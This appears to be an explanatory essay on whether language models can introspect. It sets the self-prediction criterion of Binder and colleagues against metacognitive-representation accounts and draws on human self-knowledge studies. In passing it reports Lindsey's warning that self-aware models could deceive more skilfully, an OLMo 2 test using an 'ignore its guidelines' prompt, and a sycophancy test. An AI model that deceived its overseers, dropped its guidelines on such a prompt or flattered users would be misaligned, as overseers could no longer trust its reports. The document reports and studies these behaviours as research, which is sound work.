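# Self-Prediction Advantage and Metacognitive Representation as Definitions of Introspection in Language Models

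## What it would mean for a language model to introspect

Introspection is the capacity to examine one's own mental states. A person who tells a friend what is on her mind, or admits that she is unsure of an answer, usually does so by attending to her own thoughts, without studying her behavior. Large language models produce statements of the same form about what they are thinking, how confident they are and how they reached an answer. Researchers have tried to find out by experiment whether any of these statements draw on what is happening inside the model, but they have not all tested for the same thing. Some compare the model with an outside observer of its behavior, while others examine the internal process that produces its reports.

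If a language model's self-reports were reliable, one could ask it about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analyzing its internals, and perhaps even ask whether it is suffering, as Binder, Chua and colleagues point out in *Looking Inward* (2024). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has already committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording the preferences it states, as Šekrst notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). But Lindsey warns in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model with some awareness of its own states might also be capable of more advanced deception.

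### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into fragments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which becomes "high" and "est". Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Each run is called a forward pass. Because whatever the model has already written becomes part of its input, it can get information about itself by reading its own output, just as an outside reader could.

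Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which the forward pass runs through a stack of layers. (The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12.) The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at every position and computes an update in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then works on each position separately. The layer adds its update to what was already there. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

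$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that multiplying the last layer's vector by one fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to make its prediction.

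When researchers refer to a language model's internal state, they usually mean its activations, which are the numbers it computes during a forward pass, including the contents of the residual stream. Activations depend on the input text, while the model's weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Researchers can partly interpret a model's activations as it runs, because many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of possible vectors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but a pattern for it appears partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. The model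 therefore had an internal state that affected its answer but was not visible in the text.

### Two ways to change a model

A model gets its weights in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Finetuning continues this process on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish their training stages, Šekrst puts pretraining at four trillion tokens and the first round of finetuning at about 0.6 billion. That first round uses example dialogues between a user and an assistant. Later rounds typically adjust the weights toward answers preferred by human raters or by a program trained to imitate them. The familiar chatbot behavior, including its manners and its habit of calling itself an AI,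 comes largely from these later stages.

Researchers also finetune models for experiments. Binder and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 examples, each consisting of a question about how the model would respond to some prompt, and the correct answer. Finetuning has a lasting effect because every later forward pass uses the new weights. It also makes the model's later behavior harder to interpret, since the examples may have taught it a skill, or just some facts, that it did not have before.

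The second kind of change leaves the weights alone and alters the activations during a particular run. To make a vector for a concept, researchers run the model on text that carries the concept and on comparison text that does not, record the residual stream in both cases, and subtract. Lindsey obtained a vector for "all caps" in this way, from one prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. The researchers then add the vector to the residual stream while the model processes something unrelated. In the version that Zou, Sun and colleagues use in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the operation at a chosen layer and token position is

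$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition relative to the size of the activation already there. Every later layer computes with the altered vector, and attention can carry the effect to later positions.

Small additions may have no visible effect. Stronger ones pull the output toward the concept, which is why the technique is called steering. Steering is useful for studying introspection because the experimenters know which concept they added, while the text the model reads stays the same. If the model correctly reports the concept before writing anything that would give it away, it cannot have got the answer from the text.

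### Why fluent self-description proves little

A language model's description of its own process may only imitate human descriptions. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini produced a poem and a six-step account that ran from brainstorming to revision. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most plausibly imitates the way human writers describe their work, since the training data contain many such descriptions and language models are best at reproducing patterns from training data. Lindsey makes the same point about introspective talk generally, arguing that a model can learn from its training data how to act like an introspective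 agent, whether or not it is one.

Models learn some of this talk from human writing, but developers also write some of it into the finetuning dialogues. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in different training datasets. It never occurs in the Pile, a large pretraining collection from before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the dialogues used to finetune OLMo 2.

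The finished OLMo 2 assistant gave answers that fit this history. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 samples, but it said yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and jogs through the park. These answers cannot all accurately describe one system, and the wording of the request seems to determine which one the model gives. The models in this study are very small by current standards (at most 1.4 billion parameters, or weights), so the exact pattern may well not carry over to the largest systems, but the explanation is harder to limit to small models. According to *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), later training both installs a permitted inner life, including traits such as warmth, and suppresses first-person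 claims to experiences that the model will still readily attribute to others.

Šekrst concludes that if a model's claims to be conscious are no evidence of consciousness because training produced them, then its trained denials are no evidence against it. The same caution applies to a model's reports about its confidence or reasoning. None of this shows that models cannot introspect, and Comșa and Shanahan say explicitly that being able to imitate introspection does not rule out the real thing. But a report's fluency or apparent sincerity cannot establish whether the model is introspecting, so an experimenter needs something independent of the report to check it against.

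### Facts about behavior and facts about internal states

One way to check a model's statements about itself is to compare them with its behavior. In their experiments, Binder and colleagues typically ask the model about its output for a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the number it would give to continue a sequence would be odd or even. They then give the model the sequence in a separate conversation and compare its output with its prediction. In their example, the model continues "1, 4, 6" with 2, so the right answer is "even".

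"My answer would be an even number" describes how the model is disposed to behave, and it holds whether or not the model is working on the sequence. An observer could verify it without examining the model's internals, and might well guess it after seeing enough of the model's outputs. A model can also make a true statement about itself without introspecting. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is correct when GPT-4o produces it, but Binder and colleagues consider it unlikely to be introspective, because the information was probably in the finetuning data or the prompt.

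"I am representing bread" is a different kind of claim, about the activations at certain layers and positions during the present run, which may not show in what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Patterns for "orange" and "fruits" appeared in its activations, but it wrote only the sentence about the painting. To check a report of such a state, researchers must either read the activations or have put the state there themselves by adding a vector.

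### First-order and second-order states

Suppose someone is asked for the capital of Australia and thinks "Canberra", then thinks "I'm only guessing". The first thought is about Australia, and the second is about the first thought. Philosophers call these first-order and second-order states. She could easily have had the first without the second, and answered "Canberra" with no view on how she had come by it.

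In a language model, a first-order state, such as the spider pattern, is about the input, the world or the next output. A second-order state, or metacognitive representation, would be about another of the model's own states. For example, it would represent that a thought about bread is present, which an activation of "bread" alone does not do.

Everything a language model does involves computing over its own activations, so it is easy to confuse using those activations with representing them as its own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model reads the label out from its hidden states, but no one regards that as introspection about those states. They also imagine a crude rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold.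 The rule could be highly accurate, and the activations would cause the message, but nothing in the rule would represent the activations as states of the system. They draw a comparison with programming, where any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Accuracy is the easiest thing for an experimenter to measure, but it isn't enough to show which kind of process produced a report.

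### Two questions about the same answer

The comparison with an outside observer rests on an old idea about self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your expression, your words or a physiological measurement. Philosophers call this asymmetry privileged access. It is always relative to an observer and to what that observer can see and work out.

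Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting if it predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior. This criterion tests whether the model knows something about itself that others cannot learn. One requirement in Lindsey's definition concerns how a model's reports are produced. A report of an internal state must derive from an internal representation of that state.

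The same answer can meet the first criterion for introspection and fail the second. Suppose a model predicts that it would continue a number sequence with an even number, and over many such questions it is right more often than an observer model trained on thousands of its past answers. By the first criterion, it introspects. Now suppose researchers trace the computation and find that the model silently worked out its continuation, got 2, and classified 2 as even. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism, which they call self-simulation, as a natural explanation of their results. Singh and colleagues accept that it gives the model privileged access, since an outsider cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but they deny that it involves anything second-order. The 2 is a state about the sequence, and "even" is a state about the number. The model never needs to represent that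 it is computing either of them, so its answer does not meet the second criterion.

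## The human precedent of comparing self-knowledge with what observers know

Psychologists were testing the accuracy of people's self-reports long before anyone tested those of language models. In one common design, a person reports something about herself, an observer makes the same judgment about her, and the researcher scores both against an outside measure, such as a test result or a recording of what she did. The observer's score is the baseline. If an acquaintance or even a stranger judges her as accurately as she judges herself, her accuracy is not evidence that she introspected.

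### What people say about the causes of their behavior

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't tell by introspection why they respond as they do. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorizing the word pairs doubled the frequency of the associated answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known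 brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also reported influences that had no effect. When a power saw was running in the hall during a film, 55% of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked what caused their response judge which causes are plausible instead of remembering the process. They base this judgment on theories they share with most other people in their culture. If so, an outsider who has only heard the situation described should give much the same answers, right or wrong.

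Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counselor. Versions of the file differed on five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how the factors had influenced each judgment. The observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

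Comparing the judgments of women who had read different versions of the file showed how much each factor actually mattered. For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of .94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and the observers' answers had a correlation of .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were only −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups' answers nevertheless correlated with each other at between .77 and .99. Each correlation compares only five factors, so the exact values are imprecise. The shared errors are still more informative than the shared success, because two people can reach a right answer in different ways, but a reader who was looking inward would have no reason to make the same errors as someone who had never seen the file.

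Psychologists had previously counted a correct report as evidence of awareness. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting it only if it was more accurate than the reports of observers who were given a general description of the situation and the response. Binder and colleagues' criterion for language models has the same form, although their observer has far more information.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses in their studies. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than their subjects'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also could not rule out that people are sometimes accurate about such processes, for example when interrupted in the middle of one. A 1981 critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argues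 that comparing subjects with observers is a confounded test of whether people lack access. When both are equally accurate, the result is hard to interpret, because a person with real access and a well-informed outsider could both be right.

### More data or a special route

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that others don't, such as their own history, their current sensations and what they are paying attention to. They called this knowledge of content, and distinguished it from knowledge of the mental process that leads to a response.

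Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They think he probably asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. His only advantage over an outsider is that he can make that check. Similarly, a man who knows he hates being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his bad mood better than an onlooker can, but a friend who had seen him react to it often enough would also know that he hates it.

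A person may therefore be more accurate about herself than an observer either because she has a way of knowing that works only for her own states, or because she has more of the ordinary evidence that anyone could use. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the observer the same evidence. Her advantage should then remain only if it came from a special way of knowing.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Stated and estimated weights had average correlations of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in a study of films. Other participants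 then saw all of one person's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, which Morris and colleagues take as evidence of introspection.

This seriously challenges Nisbett and Wilson, at least for choices of this kind. It does not quite settle whether participants' self-knowledge came from having more data than the observers. The observers saw 100 choices, but someone who has lived for years with a bad kitchen may have known how much kitchens matter to her before the experiment began, and no human study can give an observer all of that history.

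### Which traits each judge knows best

Vazire asked which parts of a personality the self knows best and which parts other people know best. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested her self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which sorts traits by observability and evaluativeness. Observability is how readily a trait shows in behavior, and it is high for talkativeness and low for anxiety. Evaluativeness is how desirable or undesirable a trait is, and it is high for intelligence.

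The model predicts that people will judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because others have trouble judging thoughts and feelings. It predicts that others will be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, because people have too much at stake to be objective about themselves.

The study's 165 participants rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. For measures independent of these ratings, the participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, to see who would take charge, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). They also gave a two-minute speech to stern experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then watched the videos for signs of anxiety,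 such as nervous hand and mouth movements, according to Vazire's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010).

Accuracy here means ranking people correctly. Self-ratings of anxiety, for example, are accurate if people who rate themselves as more anxious also show more signs of anxiety in the speech.

| Trait | Why it tests the model | Outside measure | More accurate judge |
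|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Hard to observe | Signs of nervousness during the speech | Self |
| Self-esteem | Hard to observe | Laboratory measure | Self |
| Assertiveness, talkativeness | Easy to observe | Behavior in laboratory tasks | Neither self nor friends |
| Intelligence | Highly evaluative | IQ test | Friends |
| Creativity | Highly evaluative | Laboratory measure | Friends |

In her essay, Vazire also expected close acquaintances to judge a person's overt behavior more accurately than the person did, but the two were equally accurate. Even strangers judged extraversion about as well as either of them.

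Vanity alone does not explain the result for intelligence. Friends often rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves, but they still gave higher ratings to the people who scored higher. Some participants overestimated themselves and others did the opposite, so self-views of traits like intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality, as Vazire writes in *Knowing Others and Being Known*.

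Later work supports parts of the model. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, tested it on 87 people whose daily lives they recorded for two days, and found modest effects. *Believing in one's abilities* summarizes a series of studies in which peers often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, as the model predicts. But both peers and the people themselves often had some insight into numerical intelligence and creativity, so friends' advantage in judging creativity is less certain than it seemed in 2010. People mostly knew more than others did about their own intrapersonal and interpersonal abilities (how well they deal with themselves and with other people).

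### Predicting everyday behavior

Experiments on language models usually ask about specific behavior rather than broad traits. The closest human counterpart is *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), by Vazire and Mehl. They first asked 61 people how accurately people predict their own everyday behavior and that of others they know well. The respondents expected people to predict their own behavior more accurately for 24 of 25 behaviors, with laughing the only exception.

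Vazire and Mehl then had 80 students rate how much they did each of these things compared with the average person. Up to three friends, relatives or partners rated each student on the same scale. For four days the students carried a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and research assistants coded what they could hear.

Across the 20 behaviors that the recordings captured well enough, the students' ratings had an average correlation of .26 with what they actually did. The combined ratings of people who knew them also averaged .26, and a single friend's ratings averaged .23. The students were better at predicting how much they argued (.28 against −.05), while the others were better at predicting how often the students attended class (.33 against .07) and talked one-on-one (.25 against −.06). With so few students and so many comparisons, some of these differences may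 be due to chance. Adding either kind of rating to the other explained, on average, about four percentage points more of the variation in behavior, so each contained information that the other lacked.

The tie is more striking because the design favored the students. They could have acted to match their own ratings, while many of the people rating them were family members or hometown friends who rarely saw them at college. Observers have also predicted more serious outcomes better than people themselves. Vazire and Mehl cite a study of heart failure patients by Rohrbaugh and colleagues, in which spouses' ratings of the patients' efficacy (roughly, their ability to cope) predicted survival over four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings.

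Whether self-reports are more accurate than observers' judgments also depends on how much the observers know. The observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study had one-line descriptions, those in Morris and colleagues' study had 100 choices, and the friends in Vazire's study could draw on everything they had learned from knowing the person. The same self-report could easily be more accurate than one of these observers' judgments and less accurate than another's.

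### Carrying the design over to language models

Some of these problems are much easier to handle with language models. Researchers can train an observer model on as many of the target's past answers as they like, whereas nobody can give a friend a complete record of someone's life. Researchers can also ask both models the same question, while Vazire and Mehl worried that their raters, who had to compare each student with "the average person", might have imagined different average people.

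Researchers can also repeat a question more easily with a model than with a person, who remembers having answered it before. They can run the model on the same prompt many times from the same starting point and measure how often it gives each response. Because the prediction and the behavior come from separate conversations, the model cannot act to make its prediction come true.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested another control for studies in which stockbrokers say how much weight they give to different facts about a stock. They proposed also asking each broker how much weight the average broker gives those facts, then checking whether his account of himself predicts his judgments better than his account of the average broker does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses the same control on language models by asking each one about itself and about AI agents in general.

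People and language models also differ in other ways that affect the comparison. People remember their own past behavior, which gives them an advantage over most observers. A language model normally has no access to its earlier conversations, so an observer trained on thousands of its answers may have more data about its behavior than it does. Two models may also have been trained on much the same text, in which case one can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. People also use themselves as a guide to others, but no two people are as alike as two copies of a model with slightly different training.

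Vazire's explanation for blind spots, that people misjudge their own intelligence because they care about the answer, also does not transfer directly to models. A model's flattering self-description may just be something it learned to produce. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves barely corresponded to people's ratings of their behavior.

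The most important difference concerns inner states, where people had their clearest advantage over observers. Vazire could check a participant's anxiety only through outward signs such as fidgeting hands, while researchers can read a language model's activations directly, or change them. But they could also give those activations to an observer, who would then have evidence about the model's inner states that the friends and strangers in Vazire's study never had about a participant's.

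## Predicting oneself better than a trained observer can

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues first reported their comparison of a model with a trained observer. They published a revised version at ICLR 2025 that defines introspection differently and reports a different set of failures.

### The definition and its revision

Both versions describe introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that cannot be derived, logically or inductively, from its training data alone. The 2024 version then makes this precise by comparing the model, M1, with a second model, M2. M1 accesses a fact F by introspection if

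1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

The second condition excludes facts that M1 learned in training, since a stronger model with the same data should be able to report them too. M2 has to be stronger so that a lack of ability can't explain its failure.

"The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not meet the definition because many models could work it out. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" meets it depends on M1's training. If that training included many corrections of M1's multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. If it included none, M1 may have learned this by introspection. Two models could therefore make the same true statement about themselves even though only one of them is introspecting.

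The published version keeps both conditions but calls them a closely related, measurable criterion instead of the definition. Binder and colleagues concede in a footnote that M2's failure does not prove that F cannot be derived from the data. An experiment can only show that particular observers failed, while "cannot be derived" covers every possible observer. The published abstract also drops the 2024 abstract's description of introspective knowledge as originating from internal states. The remaining account rules out the training data as M1's source but does not otherwise restrict how M1 arrives at the fact.

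### Asking about hypothetical behavior

Binder and colleagues asked about properties of a response because M1 could have given the response itself by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and answering the prompt. Some questions were about the response's first, second or third character or word, or whether it would start with a vowel. Others were about whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would fall in a given set, or whether the model would choose, for example, the more wealth-seeking of two options.

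The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so that they could not read the property off their own text.

The prompts in M1's 30,000 finetuning examples came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, science questions, dilemmas about wealth, and dilemmas about power. The test prompts came from six other datasets, including animal sequences, story sentences and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model had to predict the same properties in testing as in training. For example, a model that had practiced predicting the second letter of a country was tested on predicting the second letter of an animal.

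M2 trained on the same number and mix of examples, all about M1. Self-prediction training slightly changes how a model behaves, so the researchers took M2's examples from M1 after that training. This should have given M2 a slight advantage, since it learned from the same behavior it had to predict.

### One question from prompt to score

In one conversation, for example, M1 receives only the prompt "What's the next animal? Fish, Dog, Panda." and answers "Lion". The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token. The second character of M1's response is "i", so "i" becomes the correct answer.

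In a separate conversation, the researchers ask M1 what the second character of its response to this prompt would be. M1 scores 1 if it answers "i" and 0 otherwise. They ask M2 the same question and also score its answer against the second character of M1's response, "Lion", regardless of which animal M2 would have named.

An observer that expected M1 to say "Tiger" would also answer "i" and be marked correct, so a correct answer does not prove that the predictor expected the right response. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each accuracy with a baseline, the score for always giving the target's most common answer to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor can score 80% by always guessing "even".

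For item $i$, let $x_i$ be the prompt, $g_i$ the property in question and $M_1(x_i)$ the response M1 actually gives. If $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is the answer from model $M_k$, then its accuracy in predicting M1 over $N$ items is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_k \to M_1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{k,i} = g_i(M_1(x_i))\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The self-prediction advantage is

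$$A(M_1, M_2) = \mathrm{Acc}(M_1 \to M_1) - \mathrm{Acc}(M_2 \to M_1).$$

Both terms measure how well a model predicts M1. Comparing how well M1 predicts itself with how well it predicts M2 would be a mistake, because one of the two models may be easier to predict.

### Which model predicted which

Binder and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which newer models have since surpassed. On the held-out datasets, three of the four had a clear advantage in predicting themselves.

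| Target | Self-prediction | Observer | Cross-prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 70B | 36.6% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | GPT-4o | 34.9% | 13.7 points |

GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. It was also the weakest model at predicting itself, and Binder and colleagues suspect it was not capable enough to work out both a response and a property of it in one step.

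GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did, which is the kind of evidence the definition requires. The reverse pairing does not strictly satisfy the definition, because the observer, Llama, is the weaker model. It is still useful, because if GPT-4o were just better at this kind of question, it would have predicted both models more accurately than Llama did.

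Accuracies below 50% are averages over questions with two possible answers and questions with thousands, so they are not necessarily poor. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its choice would fall in a given set 92.3% of the time. It predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. The score any predictor could reach is also limited, because OpenAI's models do not always give the same response even at temperature 0. Binder, Chua and their coauthors mention this in the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, their post summarizing the paper.

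### Whether the observers had a fair chance

M1 might have started with more knowledge of itself than M2 had, perhaps from descriptions in its training data. To test this, Binder and colleagues measured how well the models predicted themselves before any finetuning. GPT-4o scored 32.6% and Llama 26.4%, and only GPT-4o beat the baseline, by a small margin. These scores may understate the models' knowledge of themselves, because the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong. The finetuned models rarely refused, so refusals cannot explain the gap between M1 and M2.

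Training M2 on more examples of this kind would probably not have closed the gap. When the researchers varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama rose from 30.8% with 1,000 to 35.2% with 10,000, then stayed about the same up to 30,000. But its 35.1% with the full 30,000 is about three points higher than its score in the main experiment, and using that figure reduces Llama's advantage from almost 17 points to 13.

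In the online discussion, the researchers add that self-prediction accuracy leveled off similarly in earlier, unreported runs. They suggest that finetuning mostly brings out an ability the models already have. If so, M1 learned more about how to answer such questions than about itself from its 30,000 examples.

A reader of the post pointed out that M2's training questions addressed it as "you" although the answers described another model. The researchers replied that they doubted this mattered after so many examples, but had not tested it. In the published paper's test, replacing "you" with "another model" changed GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6% accuracy in predicting itself.

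Another reader proposed that finetuning had only taught the models to ignore the hypothetical wording and treat the question as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" The researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" probably have little effect. They had proposed self-simulation as the likely mechanism, and their definition requires nothing more elaborate, as long as M2 cannot reach the same answer from the data.

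### Predicting how likely each response is

The finetuning examples contained only M1's most probable response to each prompt, not how probable that response was. If M1 could still predict these probabilities, it would have to use something beyond its examples.

Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Asked for the second character of its response, a perfectly calibrated model would answer "a" 70% of the time, because both "cat" and "bat" have it. Binder and colleagues put 1,000 prompts to the models 20 times each, this time letting the software pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. They sorted the possible answers into $B$ groups by how often they were actually true of the response. The calibration error is the average gap

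$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{q}_b\right|,$$

where $\bar{p}_b$ is the average actual probability in group $b$ and $\bar{q}_b$ is the average probability with which the model predicted those answers.

This second line of evidence is solid for GPT-4o but mixed for Llama. GPT-4o's self-predictions were better calibrated than the cross-predictions on all four properties compared. For Llama, the calibration error on the second character of animal names was 23.0 percentage points before training, 8.7 after self-prediction training and 21.3 after cross-prediction training. But on questions about which ethical stance the model would take, the error was higher with self-prediction training (25.3) than with cross-prediction training (19.5).

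### Changing the behavior and asking again

A model might also predict itself from stored facts about how it tends to respond, but those facts would go out of date if its behavior changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were ordinary prompts and responses, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. The training also changed how GPT-4o responded to prompts it had not seen.

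In the paper's illustration, the original model continues the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia, and the changed model continues it with China. The changed model is predicting its current behavior if it gives "h" as the second character of its continuation, and the original model's behavior if it gives "o".

The researchers scored the changed model on prompts where the old and new responses differed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. When a property has only two possible answers, every prediction must match one behavior or the other, so guessing would give 50%. On ethical stance, one such property, 76.0% of predictions matched the new behavior. The averages barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the possibility that finetuning had just made the model more predictable (36.3% for new behavior and 21.3% for old).

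GPT-4 gave similar results. Llama had the largest advantage over its observer, but its results here were weaker. When it had to say whether its answer would fall in a given set, 69.6% of its predictions still matched its old behavior. Models also lost their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used many more than 1,000 examples to change their behavior.

This test has no observer model, M2. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same examples would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they did not measure how well an observer could have predicted the change. The result is therefore evidence that the predictions do not come from stored facts, but it does not show a self-prediction advantage as the formula defines it.

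Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect when behavior changed only as a byproduct of training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that names an answer. The training labels described the model's behavior before this training, but the training shifted that behavior somewhat, so some labels no longer fit. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behavior rather than the outdated labels 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments about stories from Reddit, and 63% on requests that it might refuse.

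The effect appeared only when the training also penalized the model for departing from its original answers. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted further, and its explanations described its old behavior better than its new behavior. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. In the model trained with the penalty, copied activations that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations too, with a correlation of .89, which suggests that both depend on much the same computation. They do not claim that this is metacognitive awareness.

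### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues could not get models to predict properties that depend on a long response. Most models did no better than the baseline when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of an answer they would give, or whether a movie review they would write would be positive. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to work out a word or two of its response internally, but not a whole story.

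The trained models also did not improve on most other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before self-prediction training and 0.48 after. It did improve on one task, from 0.26 to 0.41, but that task asks a model to predict its own tokens and so closely resembles the training. The training did not clearly help copies of the model coordinate with each other.

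In the 2024 version's test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, Llama did not predict itself better than an observer did. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was 74.5% accurate, far above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. Without GPT-4o's result for comparison, Llama's score would have looked like good evidence of self-knowledge. The published version omits this comparison and reports instead that ordinary self-prediction training did not significantly improve GPT-4o's ability to detect such biases in itself.

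Sycophancy is also more useful for a model to report than the second letter of an animal's name. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a model's predictions on their simple tasks, because one can run the prompt and read the output.

### What the observers did not see

The definition requires M2 to have M1's training data, but in the experiment M2 had only samples of M1's behavior. Binder and colleagues say they assume the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose. They had little choice, since a model's full training data is usually too large to finetune another large model on.

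The samples were better than the training data in one respect, because they showed M2 exactly the kind of answer it would have to give. But they covered only six datasets, while M1's training data had shaped its responses to everything, including the animal sequences and exam questions in the test. An observer with all of that data might have done better. However, a new model trained on the data from scratch might be so similar to M1 that it could often predict M1's answer by giving its own. The definition does not specify whether such a near-copy would count as an outside observer.

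The measured advantage therefore shows only that M1 can predict its own behavior better than particular models trained on up to 30,000 of its answers, which is less than the definition requires. Blandfort and Pawar regard a baseline built from other models' behavior as a stronger control than an imitator trained on a finite set of examples.

### Newer tests with mixed results

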